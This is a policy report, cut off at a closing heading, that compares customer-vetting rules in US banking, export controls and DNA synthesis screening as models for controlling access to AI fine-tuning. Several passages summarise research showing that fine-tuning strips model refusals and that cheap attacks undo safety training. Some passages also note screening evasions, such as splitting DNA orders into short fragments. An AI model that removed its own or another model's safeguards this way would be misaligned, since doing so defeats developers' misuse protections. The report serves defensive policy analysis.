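# Know-your-customer rules in banking, export control and DNA synthesis as models for access to AI fine-tuning

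## Fine-tuning access and the idea of checking customers

Sellers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, and often what the customer wants the product for, before and during service. Banks check account holders, exporters check foreign buyers of sensitive goods, and DNA synthesis companies check the laboratories that order from them. In each case, the private company that earns money from the sale also has to decide who may not buy. AI developers face a similar decision when a customer asks to fine-tune one of their models, that is, to train it further on the customer's own data so that it behaves differently. Such training can remove safeguards that the developer built in.

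### How developers sell fine-tuning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer first trains a general model, then trains it again to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Fine-tuning continues this training with examples supplied by a customer. A hospital may fine-tune a model to write discharge notes in its own format, and a law firm may fine-tune one to sort contracts the way its partners do.

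Fine-tuning access is usually sold in the way described in OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer uploads a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should have given. OpenAI trains the model on the file, which changes the model's weights and may take minutes or hours. The customer then receives a name for the new model and sends requests to it over the internet, as with any other OpenAI model. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

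The customer never holds the new weights in this sale. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes the same arrangement for the models Microsoft hosts. Customers have exclusive use of a model they have fine-tuned and may delete it at any time, but they cannot download it. With hosted access like this, the company that runs the model can inspect the training file, monitor later requests and cut the customer off, though how much it can learn from a training file is a hard question.

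An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and fine-tune it without the developer's consent. Publication has benefits, including the outside research and testing that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts in its favor, but it also ends the developer's control. Egan and Heim (2023) made the same distinction for AI chips in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Nobody can recall a chip after export, whereas a company that rents out computing power over the internet can suspend a customer at any stage.

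Some services fall in between. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sells one called Tinker. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers keep their data and write their own training code, while the company supplies the machines, computes each update to the weights and stores the results. Tinker's models include open-weight ones from the Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek families. Thinking Machines Lab could turn a customer away, but with a good deal of engineering work that customer could download those open weights and train them on machines rented elsewhere.

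Fine-tuning of closed models is increasingly limited to customers whom the seller already knows or has picked. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI offered it for its GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini. Since then OpenAI has begun to close its self-serve platform. On May 7, 2026, it shut out organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027, but their existing models will work until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft sells one kind of fine-tuning for GPT-5, in which the model learns from grades on its own answers, but only by invitation,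 according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

### Why it is riskier than ordinary use

When a model refuses a request, an ordinary user can rephrase it or try a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the refusal), but neither changes the model. Fine-tuning does, because it adjusts the weights that the model's refusals depend on.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer has no bad intent. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the established finding that models refuse fewer harmful requests after specialized fine-tuning, even when the training data is entirely harmless. Its measurements also suggest that a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only with simple questions could miss the problem. One test model, a small Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data,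 still refused all of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated attack that searches for text able to break a refusal succeeded 31 percent of the time. The attack's success rate fell to 4 percent after the researchers changed the model's weights to strengthen the original model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. The models tested are old and small, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current ones.

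People can also strip safeguards on purpose. The experiments that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects include one that undid the safety training of a large open-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another that removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Hosting a model therefore does not guarantee that its safeguards will hold, but it does change the cost of an attack and the chance of reversing it, since nobody can withdraw a published model.

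One response is to vet customers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes this among its defenses against misuse. A developer can restrict a model with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses. This leaves open how to do the vetting, which banks have practiced the longest.

### Four questions from a bank

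Suppose two partners set up a company to import furniture and want to open a bank account. The bank asks for the company's registration papers and the passports of the people who own and run it. It also asks what the company does and what kinds of payments to expect. For as long as the account is open, the bank compares the payments with those answers.

For an American bank, these steps correspond to the four duties in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the rule. The bank must verify the customer's identity, verify the identity of the beneficial owners if the customer is a company, understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, and monitor the account. A beneficial owner is a person who owns or controls the company. The bank must look for anyone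 with a stake of 25 percent or more, and for an individual who controls the company, whatever that person's stake.

Stripped of the banking detail, a gatekeeper can ask a customer four things:

- Who are you?
- Who stands behind you?
- Is your purpose legitimate?
- Does your later conduct match it?

A customer can pass one of these checks and fail the next. A forged passport is meant to defeat the identity check. A properly registered company with a real director passes that check but may still be buying for somebody else, which comes out only if the seller asks who is behind the company. A famous university passes both checks, yet the student who placed the order in its name may have no good reason to want a pathogen's genes. Even a truthful answer about purpose can stop being true, as when a tractor factory buys a machine tool and resells it a year later to a missile plant.

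Banks and DNA synthesis companies ask about a customer's purpose for different reasons. Under FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a bank asks in order to build a risk profile, a description of what is normal for the customer that helps it spot unusual payments. It seldom has to judge whether importing furniture, for example, is a good enough reason to hold an account. A DNA synthesis company that receives an order for part of a dangerous virus needs a legitimacy check, which establishes that the customer has a credible, lawful reason for the order, as well as proof of identity. An AI developer that offers fine-tuning might ask for both reasons, to learn what a normal training job looks like for a hospital and to find out why a customer needs a model that answers questions about toxins.

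Of the checks on customers, monitoring their later conduct depends most on how the product is sold. Banks hold their customers' money, so they can keep monitoring how it is used. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) calls for them to monitor for suspicious transactions and update customer information in proportion to the risk. A company that hosts fine-tuned models can monitor its customers in much the same way, but a developer that has published its weights cannot, because its relationship with the customer ends at the download.

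### What the older regimes guard against

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules make it harder for criminals to pass off the proceeds of crime as lawful income, and for terrorists to raise and move funds. The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to FinCEN, most financial institutions have had to run customer identification programs since 2003. A 2016 rule added a general duty to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers.

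Export controls are meant to keep weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) away from hostile states and weapons programs. The United States has had a standing peacetime system since 1949, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now runs the part that covers dual-use goods. BIS focuses on who will finally hold an item (the end user) and what they will use it for (the end use).

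Screening of DNA orders is much newer. It guards against people ordering the genes for a dangerous virus or toxin by mail. A group of large manufacturers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Manufacturers check the customer and compare the ordered DNA with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins (sequence screening).

### Error rates and evasion rates

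Any such check can stop or delay a customer who was entitled to the product (a false positive) or let through one it should have stopped (a false negative). Making the check stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

When prohibited customers are rare, most alarms are false even if the screening is good. Suppose a DNA manufacturer receives 10,000 orders in a year, ten of them from people who should not have the DNA. Its screening stops eight of those ten and also holds up 200 honest orders. The false negative rate is two in ten, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is 200 in 9,990, or about 2 percent, but 200 of the 208 held orders came from honest customers.

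The evasion rate is a different quantity, the share of all prohibited customers, money or goods that gets through. Suppose that 30 more people with the same bad intentions never approach this manufacturer, because they know of one that does not screen, and buy there. Of 40 prohibited customers, eight have failed and 32 have their DNA. The evasion rate is 80 percent, although the first manufacturer's false negative rate is still 20 percent. With S for the prohibited customers whom the check stops, M for those it misses and U for those who succeed by going around it:

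false negative rate = M / (S + M)

evasion rate = (M + U) / (S + M + U)

U is hard to measure because people who avoid a check leave no trace in the records of the company that runs it. Outsiders have to estimate U or do without it, and much of the available evidence is about things that are easier to measure.

A test order is one such measurement. An investigator or researcher poses as a customer who ought to be refused and sees whether the seller delivers. If 40 of 50 test orders succeed, the estimated false negative rate for that disguise among those sellers is 80 percent. Real offenders may be clumsier or more patient than the tester, and they choose where to buy, so this figure would match the evasion rate in the previous example only by coincidence.

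In an end-use check, officials visit or otherwise verify the recipient of an export, before or after shipment. If they check 100 recipients and find 20 in breach, they learn what share of the inspected customers broke the rules, but not the false negative rate, which is the share of rule-breakers who got past the license application. If officials pick recipients who look suspicious, 20 percent overstates the breach rate among licensed exports as a whole. The figure also excludes all shipments smuggled without a license.

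Which of these numbers matters most depends on the harm. A banking regime that stopped a fifth of criminal money instead of a tenth would do more good, even though most of the money would still get through. With a pathogen, one success may be enough, so a single successful test order is serious evidence even though it doesn't give a rate. Fine-tuning doesn't fully fit either pattern. One customer can use a model stripped of its safeguards thousands of times, but a host that notices can switch the model off. Customers can also avoid the check by using open-weight models, which trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

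A developer that sells fine-tuning can monitor a hosted model after the sale but can do nothing about a model it has published. Which parts of the banking, export and DNA synthesis rules would work for such a developer?

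## What banks, exporters and DNA makers must do, and who supervises them

Banks have the most detailed duties and the closest supervision. American law requires them to check new customers, and government examiners verify that they do. Exporters can ship most goods without a license, but some items and buyers require one, and an exporter can be held responsible for what it knew about a customer. DNA manufacturers have mostly screened orders voluntarily. Under a White House policy of November 2026, they will have to screen orders to sell to federally funded researchers, but not to sell to anyone else.

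### Opening and watching a bank account

A bank needs an anti-money laundering (AML) compliance program before it takes its first customer. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) traces the core of these programs to a 1992 law that set out four parts, which bankers call pillars: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Congress made the programs compulsory in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and FinCEN later added customer due diligence, sometimes called the fifth pillar. Casinos, securities brokers, insurance companies, money transmitters and dealers in precious metals must also run AML programs.

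When the two furniture importers come in to open their account, the bank first identifies the customer. It must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number (normally a taxpayer number for an American), or the equivalent details for a company. Within a reasonable time, it must verify enough of these details to believe that it knows who the customer is, using documents or other records, such as a credit bureau's. It keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes. Since mid-2025, regulators have let banks get the taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer, according to Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026).

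Next the bank identifies the people behind the company. Because the ownership threshold is 25 percent, it may have to name up to four owners, as well as the person in control. The bank can generally accept the company's answer about who these people are unless it knows of a reason to doubt it. It must verify each person's identity, but it doesn't have to verify that they own the shares. A criminal who persuades a cousin with a clean record to sign as owner may therefore pass the check, and the bank's best chance of noticing is by examining the company's payments later.

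Until FinCEN lifted the requirement in February 2026, banks had to collect the owners' details again whenever the same company opened another account. On November 17 FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule, with comments due by January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm welcomes the change because asking the same customer the same questions achieves little and causes annoyance.

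The other parts of the proposal are more contentious. FinCEN would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors warrant it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. FinCEN presents both changes as protection against illicit finance, but they also carry out a presidential order that links financial risk to unlawful immigration. WilmerHale warns banks that Congress, the states or a later administration may want to know why they asked about immigration status. Once a government requires companies to collect information about their customers, it can use that requirement for new purposes.

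Banks must still ask companies who their owners are, but they have lost the prospect of checking American companies' answers against a government register, which might have exposed false ones. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, and reporting began in 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. A final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, and they have to report only their non-American owners.

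Federal rules require enhanced checks on accounts that American banks hold for foreign banks, and on private banking accounts of $1 million or more for people from abroad. A private banker must ask where a foreign client's money came from, and must look most closely at senior foreign officials, their families and close associates, because their wealth may come from bribes. The bank decides which other customers are risky. It might ask a business that handles a lot of cash for more documents and review its account every year, but do neither for a salaried teacher.

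Software does most of the monitoring and picks out unusual payments for staff to review. A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose and doesn't fit what the customer normally does. Suppose the importers said they would pay a factory in Vietnam once a month, but strangers deposit cash in the account every day. Unless the importers have a good explanation, the bank should report them, normally within 30 days of noticing the deposits, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

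The threshold for reporting is deliberately low. The bank needs no proof, customers cannot successfully sue it for making the report, and filing one does not oblige it to close the account. Investigators can search FinCEN's database and combine reports from different banks. The bank must keep the report secret, even from the customer. That rule made many banks reluctant to explain anything to customers, so in September 2026 regulators issued a joint statement on what banks may say. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may tell a customer that suspected fraud is the reason for a delay or a closed account, and may ask about the source of funds, as long as it doesn't reveal whether a report exists.

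Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything. FinCEN can lower this threshold for particular places. Until March 2027, money services businesses (such as check cashers and money transmitters) along parts of the southwest border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

### When one bank turns a customer away

A customer refused by one bank can try another. Section 314 of the PATRIOT Act partly addresses this problem. Under subsection (a), investigators give FinCEN the names of suspects, and FinCEN circulates them to banks, which have two weeks to search their records and report any match. Subsection (b) lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing.

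To use subsection (b), a bank must register with FinCEN, confirm that the other institution has registered too, and keep the information it receives secure. It may use the information to decide whether to open or keep an account. The law protects a bank that follows these rules from lawsuits over the sharing, including claims that it violated a customer's privacy. Banks may share the facts behind a suspicious activity report, but not the report itself.

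Banking is the only one of the three regimes with general legal protection for gatekeepers who warn each other about customers. The protection removes a legal obstacle to sharing warnings, but sharing is voluntary and the protection adds little incentive to do it. No bank has to tell the others whom it has refused, and there is no common register of refusals. A bank that wants to warn another must also know which one to contact.

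### Who checks the banks

A bank's federal regulator inspects its program, usually every 12 to 18 months. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) split the state-chartered banks between them, and the National Credit Union Administration examines credit unions. Examiners read the policies and check how staff handled a sample of accounts and alerts. FinCEN writes the main rules and can impose penalties itself. Willful violations can bring civil fines and up to five years in prison, or ten if they are part of a wider pattern of crime.

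Banks have long complained that examiners care more about complete files than about catching criminals, and the Treasury Secretary has likewise criticized a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". In April 2026 FinCEN and three of the banking regulators proposed reforms to banks' compliance programs, and the Federal Reserve followed in July.

McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that a bank would have to establish a program that meets the requirements, then maintain it by carrying it out "in all material respects". Once a bank has properly established its program, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in carrying it out, according to a fact sheet from FinCEN (2026). They would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some of these actions, which they have never had to do. The Federal Reserve's version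 would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

This would let banks spend less on low-risk customers, which is sensible if most of those customers are harmless. FinCEN's 2024 proposal, now withdrawn, drew complaints that it would add cost, especially for small institutions, without making the programs work better. A weakness of the new version is that a bank with a well-designed program but careless staff would have less to fear from its examiners until the carelessness became serious. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the change would take effect 12 months after a final rule. Comments closed on June 9, 2026, so on that timetable the existing program rules would stay in force until at least June 2027.

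The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, is a supervisor of sorts for countries. It publishes recommendations on customer checks, suspicious transactions and company ownership, and sends experts to assess how well each country follows them. It cannot fine banks, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries as riskier, so governments work hard to stay off the lists. Since 2022 the task force's standard on company ownership has called for a register of owners or an equally efficient alternative. The American exemption for domestic companies makes that standard harder to meet.

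### Selling a controlled item abroad

An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, which gives sensitive dual-use goods, software and technology a code based on technical details, such as how precisely a machine tool can cut. The code and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a license. Most consumer goods are not on the list and can go to most countries without one, but a manufacturer of advanced milling machines has to consider these rules for nearly every foreign order.

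The exporter then checks the parties to the sale, including any middleman, against the government's lists. The Entity List is the best known. The Denied Persons List names people and companies that have lost the right to take part in American exports, and the Unverified List names recipients whose reliability BIS could not confirm. The government combines these and other lists in one searchable file, so screening a name takes seconds, but it takes longer to tell apart two companies with similar names or to recognize one company under two names.

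Exporters can still supply a company on the Entity List if BIS grants a license, and how often it does so depends heavily on who runs the agency. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts more than 2,100 licenses granted for listed companies under the Biden administration, most of them for China's Huawei and SMIC, compared with 16 new ones between April and December 2025. BIS now describes the earlier practice as rubber-stamping. The report doesn't give the number of applications, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from it, but the figures do show that BIS can apply the same list strictly or loosely.

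Checking names and codes doesn't catch every risky sale, so exporters must also watch for red flags. Examples published by BIS include a buyer who won't say what the product is for and a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as a high-end laser ordered by a bakery. Others are a customer who offers cash for an expensive machine and declines the usual installation and training, and a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. None of these proves wrongdoing, but an exporter who sees one has to clear up the doubt, apply for a license or drop the sale.

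Much of export law depends on what the exporter knew. For example, goods that normally need no license may need one if the exporter knows they will go to a missile program. The legal definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness when someone disregards plain facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A company therefore can't protect itself by telling its sales team to stop asking questions. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS relied on this idea in a 2025 case against Cadence Design Systems, an American chip-design software company that had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of a listed Chinese defense university.

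Without red flags or a specific requirement, an exporter has no general duty to verify what a customer says. A bank must ask every ordinary corporate customer who owns it, but an exporter with an unlisted buyer and an item that needs no license can simply ship. Export controls focus on the minority of sales where the item, destination or buyer has already raised concern.

For some of those sales, the exporter must obtain an end-user statement, in which the buyer and the final recipient sign a description of how they will use the item and where it will stay. Investigators can hold a buyer to this statement, but it does little to stop one who is willing to lie. Miller & Chevalier list false end-user statements and front companies among the methods that came up in recent cases.

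If the sale needs a license, the government decides whether it can go ahead. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can draw on intelligence that no exporter has. BIS may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. By its own count, it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In banking, by contrast, no official tells a bank in advance whether to accept a customer. Licensing takes time, but it takes the decision away from a company that may be poorly equipped to make it and has a financial interest in approving the sale.

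### How BIS supervises exporters

Exporters must keep records for five years, and BIS asks for them when it has a reason, rather than sending examiners on a regular schedule. It learns about violations from tips, customs data, intelligence and companies that report their own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. It also runs end-use checks, mostly through officers at American embassies. In fiscal year 2025, almost all of these checks took place after shipment.

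A willful violation of the export rules can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value or just under $400,000, whichever is greater, even if the exporter broke the rules by mistake. It can take away a company's right to export altogether. BIS's staff is small for the size of American trade but growing. Miller & Chevalier report a $44 million increase in its enforcement budget for 2026 and a request for $215 million more in 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team.

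Exporters have no general arrangement for telling each other whom they have refused, and competitors who discuss customers may face antitrust problems. Government lists partly make up for this, because when BIS lists a buyer it considers dangerous, every exporter can see the name that day. But a buyer that several companies have turned away stays off the lists until the government finds out about it.

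### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

For many years the Entity List covered only the companies and addresses it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and order through it, and the restrictions did not automatically apply to the subsidiary. An exporter that noticed the connection might treat it as a red flag.

BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which it published on September 30, 2025. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company holds 30 percent of a buyer and another holds 25 percent, the rule covers the buyer, because their combined stake is 55 percent.

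BIS borrowed the method from Treasury sanctions, where ownership also passes down a chain. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the listed company's economic share in the buyer is only 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). The rule still covers the buyer because the share reaches 50 percent at each step.

The Affiliates Rule would make exporters' checks harder, because they would have to find out who owns their customers as well as match names against a list. Those customers are often in countries where company records are closed or out of date, and exporters could not assume that a customer was clear of the rule if its ownership stayed unclear. This would bring exporters closer to banks, although banks look for any individual who owns at least 25 percent of a customer, while exporters would look for listed companies that together own at least 50 percent.

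Exporters had to follow the rule for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, in response to trade negotiations with China. The rule was due to return on November 10, 2026, but one day earlier BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

The notice gives no reason, but its timing suggests a link to trade talks with China. Also on November 9, China's commerce ministry said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links that decision to the latest round of talks. The future of the Affiliates Rule seems to depend more on those talks than on how many listed companies buy through subsidiaries.

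### Extra checks for advanced chips

BIS asks for more from companies that make or export the chips used to train and run AI models. Many chip designers own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes the chips. Often another company packages and tests them. A restricted company could conceal its role by ordering through an unknown designer, because the foundry would see only the design and the purchase order.

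In January 2025 BIS responded with its Due Diligence Rule, which is still in force. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are powerful data-center processors and so need a license for many destinations. The manufacturer has to overcome this presumption, which it can do if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be such a processor. The rule also introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, reports to BIS, and public lists of approved designers and packaging companies.

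The form is useful because it makes a foundry record what it has learned about a designer, but the presumption has a larger effect. In an ordinary export, the seller may sell to a customer if it knows nothing bad about them, whereas under the presumption a lack of information counts against the sale. An unknown designer can get approval from BIS once and then deal with many foundries, without each one repeating the whole investigation.

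Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule leaves unapproved designers with fewer ways around the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. An exporter also now needs a license, even for chips that are not shipped to China, if it knows that they will go into a data center that rents significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

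"Significant" means a combined processing performance above 12 million on BIS's scale for chips, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors. Data centers that share work over a network count together. The duty continues after the sale. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, that change of use also needs a license.

A chip seller must therefore ask who its customer's customers are and what may change after delivery. The control still depends on "knowledge", so the exporter may be blameless if a data center's operator conceals its clients well. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over how BIS counts linked data centers and how it views arrangements made before the rule.

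### Screening an order for DNA

A DNA manufacturer receives an order as a string of letters that stand for the chemical units of DNA. Screening software checks both the string and the proteins it could encode. Many genes occur in both harmful and harmless microbes, so flagging every sequence that resembles a pathogen's would cause constant false alarms. Instead, the software usually flags an order if the closest known sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen, and lets it pass if a harmless relative is just as close.

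A specialist then reviews the flagged order. If it does contain a sequence of concern, the manufacturer checks whether the customer is legitimate, including whether they work at the institution they name, whether the laboratory studies this organism, and whether its biosafety officer has approved the project. The manufacturer may look at earlier publications or call a supervisor. If it cannot settle its doubts, it should refuse the order and tell the FBI. It has no licensing office to refer difficult domestic orders to, so it must decide for itself.

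Manufacturers also screen customers whose orders raise no alarm. They confirm who the buyer is, check the name against sanctions and export lists, and look for unusual requests, such as delivery to a private home. Only dangerous orders get the full legitimacy check, which takes a person's time.

Screening by DNA makers has been almost entirely voluntary. No American statute requires a manufacturer to screen every order from a domestic customer. Americans do need government approval to possess genetic material that can produce certain dangerous viruses, and exporters need a license to send genes from listed pathogens to most countries.

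In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance recommending that companies screen customers, screen orders of double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long, and keep records for eight years. It was the government's first guidance on the subject, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a manufacturers' group, created its own screening protocol in 2009 and revised it in 2017 and 2024. Its members promise to screen both the sequence and the customer for every gene they sell. The protocol binds only companies that join the consortium, which has no power to inspect or fine others.

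The health department updated its guidance in October 2023 but kept it voluntary. The new version also covers RNA and single-stranded DNA, lowers the recommended length to 50 units after an adjustment period, and includes resellers and benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

### From advice to a condition of funding

The White House made the first attempt to pressure suppliers to follow the advice in April 2024. It told recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and synthesizers only from suppliers that follow the screening rules, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness. The framework applied to buyers because no law allowed the government to order sellers to screen. A supplier qualified by attesting that it screened orders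 and customers, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, but nobody checked whether the attestation was true.

The range of sequences that suppliers screen for was also due to widen under the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the framework, suppliers should try to screen for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if those sequences don't come from a regulated organism. A broader definition was to follow on October 13, 2026, but an executive order of May 5, 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The agencies missed that deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers did not know what the government would want from them.

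The replacement came on November 5, 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that supports mandatory screening. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, report unresolved concerns, and pass every order of 50 units or more through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

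NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send test orders to suppliers and screeners to see what gets through. For the first time, the regime will have something like a bank examiner, which will test results as well as paperwork. Benchtop synthesizers will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so a supplier cannot withhold them to protect a sale.

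The penalties fall mainly on recipients of government funding. A researcher who buys from the wrong supplier can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Because payment depends on compliance, falsely assuring the government of compliance can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

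Biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy but pointed out weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes several. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 units from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

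Esvelt's objection is relevant to information sharing between suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own orders, and a piece too short to screen produces no report that the authorities could combine with others. Under the policy, suppliers report suspicions to the government, as banks do, but they have no legally protected way to share information with each other, such as section 314(b) gives banks, and no duty to tell competitors about a customer they refused.

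The policy's largest gap is in its legal basis. A company, private laboratory or individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers with both federally funded and other customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but they are not required to, and suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

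### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would move toward that. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law covering all sellers, resellers and manufacturers of synthesizers in the American market, and hopes it will become law early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

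Mandatory screening has unusual support from the industry it would regulate. Large American manufacturers have endorsed a screening law for the whole market, because they already pay for screening and compete with companies that don't. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from a think tank that generally favors free markets, argues that a common duty would remove the commercial advantage of skipping the checks. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026). Hopkins (2026) warns in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves.

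Britain and the European Union have not gone much further. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would place binding duties on sellers of high-risk synthetic DNA, but it has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins expects the American market to partly substitute for a treaty, since foreign suppliers will have to meet American standards to sell to American researchers. Companies that sell only in their home countries would not have that incentive.

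### The duties side by side

The table describes American rules as of early December 2026. It lists the voluntary guidance on DNA synthesis separately from the funding policy, which is still coming into force.

| | Banks | Exporters | DNA manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a check** | A new account, then unusual payments for as long as it stays open | A controlled item, a restricted destination, a listed party or a red flag | Under the guidance and the consortium's protocol, every covered order; a dangerous sequence leads to a legitimacy check. Under the funding policy, orders of 50 units or more |
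| **What the gatekeeper collects** | Identity details, beneficial owners, purpose of the account, payment records | Item code, names of the parties, end use, and for some sales an end-user statement or license | The sequence, the customer's identity and, for dangerous sequences, evidence of a lawful purpose |
| **Who supervises** | Federal bank examiners and FinCEN | BIS, through licenses, end-use checks and investigations | Nobody under the voluntary guidance; NIST and the funding agencies under the new policy |
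| **Penalty** | Civil fines; up to five years in prison for willful violations, or ten in aggravated cases | Civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum; up to 20 years in prison; loss of export rights | None for ignoring the guidance; under the policy, loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and False Claims Act cases |
| **Whether gatekeepers share refusals** | They may share suspicions under section 314(b), with legal protection, but need not | No general system; the government publishes lists of restricted parties | No duty to tell competitors; under the policy, flagged orders go to federal authorities |

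## Undercover tests of the checks

Researchers and government investigators have posed as customers whom a careful seller would question or turn away, to find out what sellers ask in practice. Some ended the test after the seller's first reply, while others paid and took delivery. A few sellers had no legal duty to check anyone, which affects how much blame they deserve.

### Buying a company with no name attached

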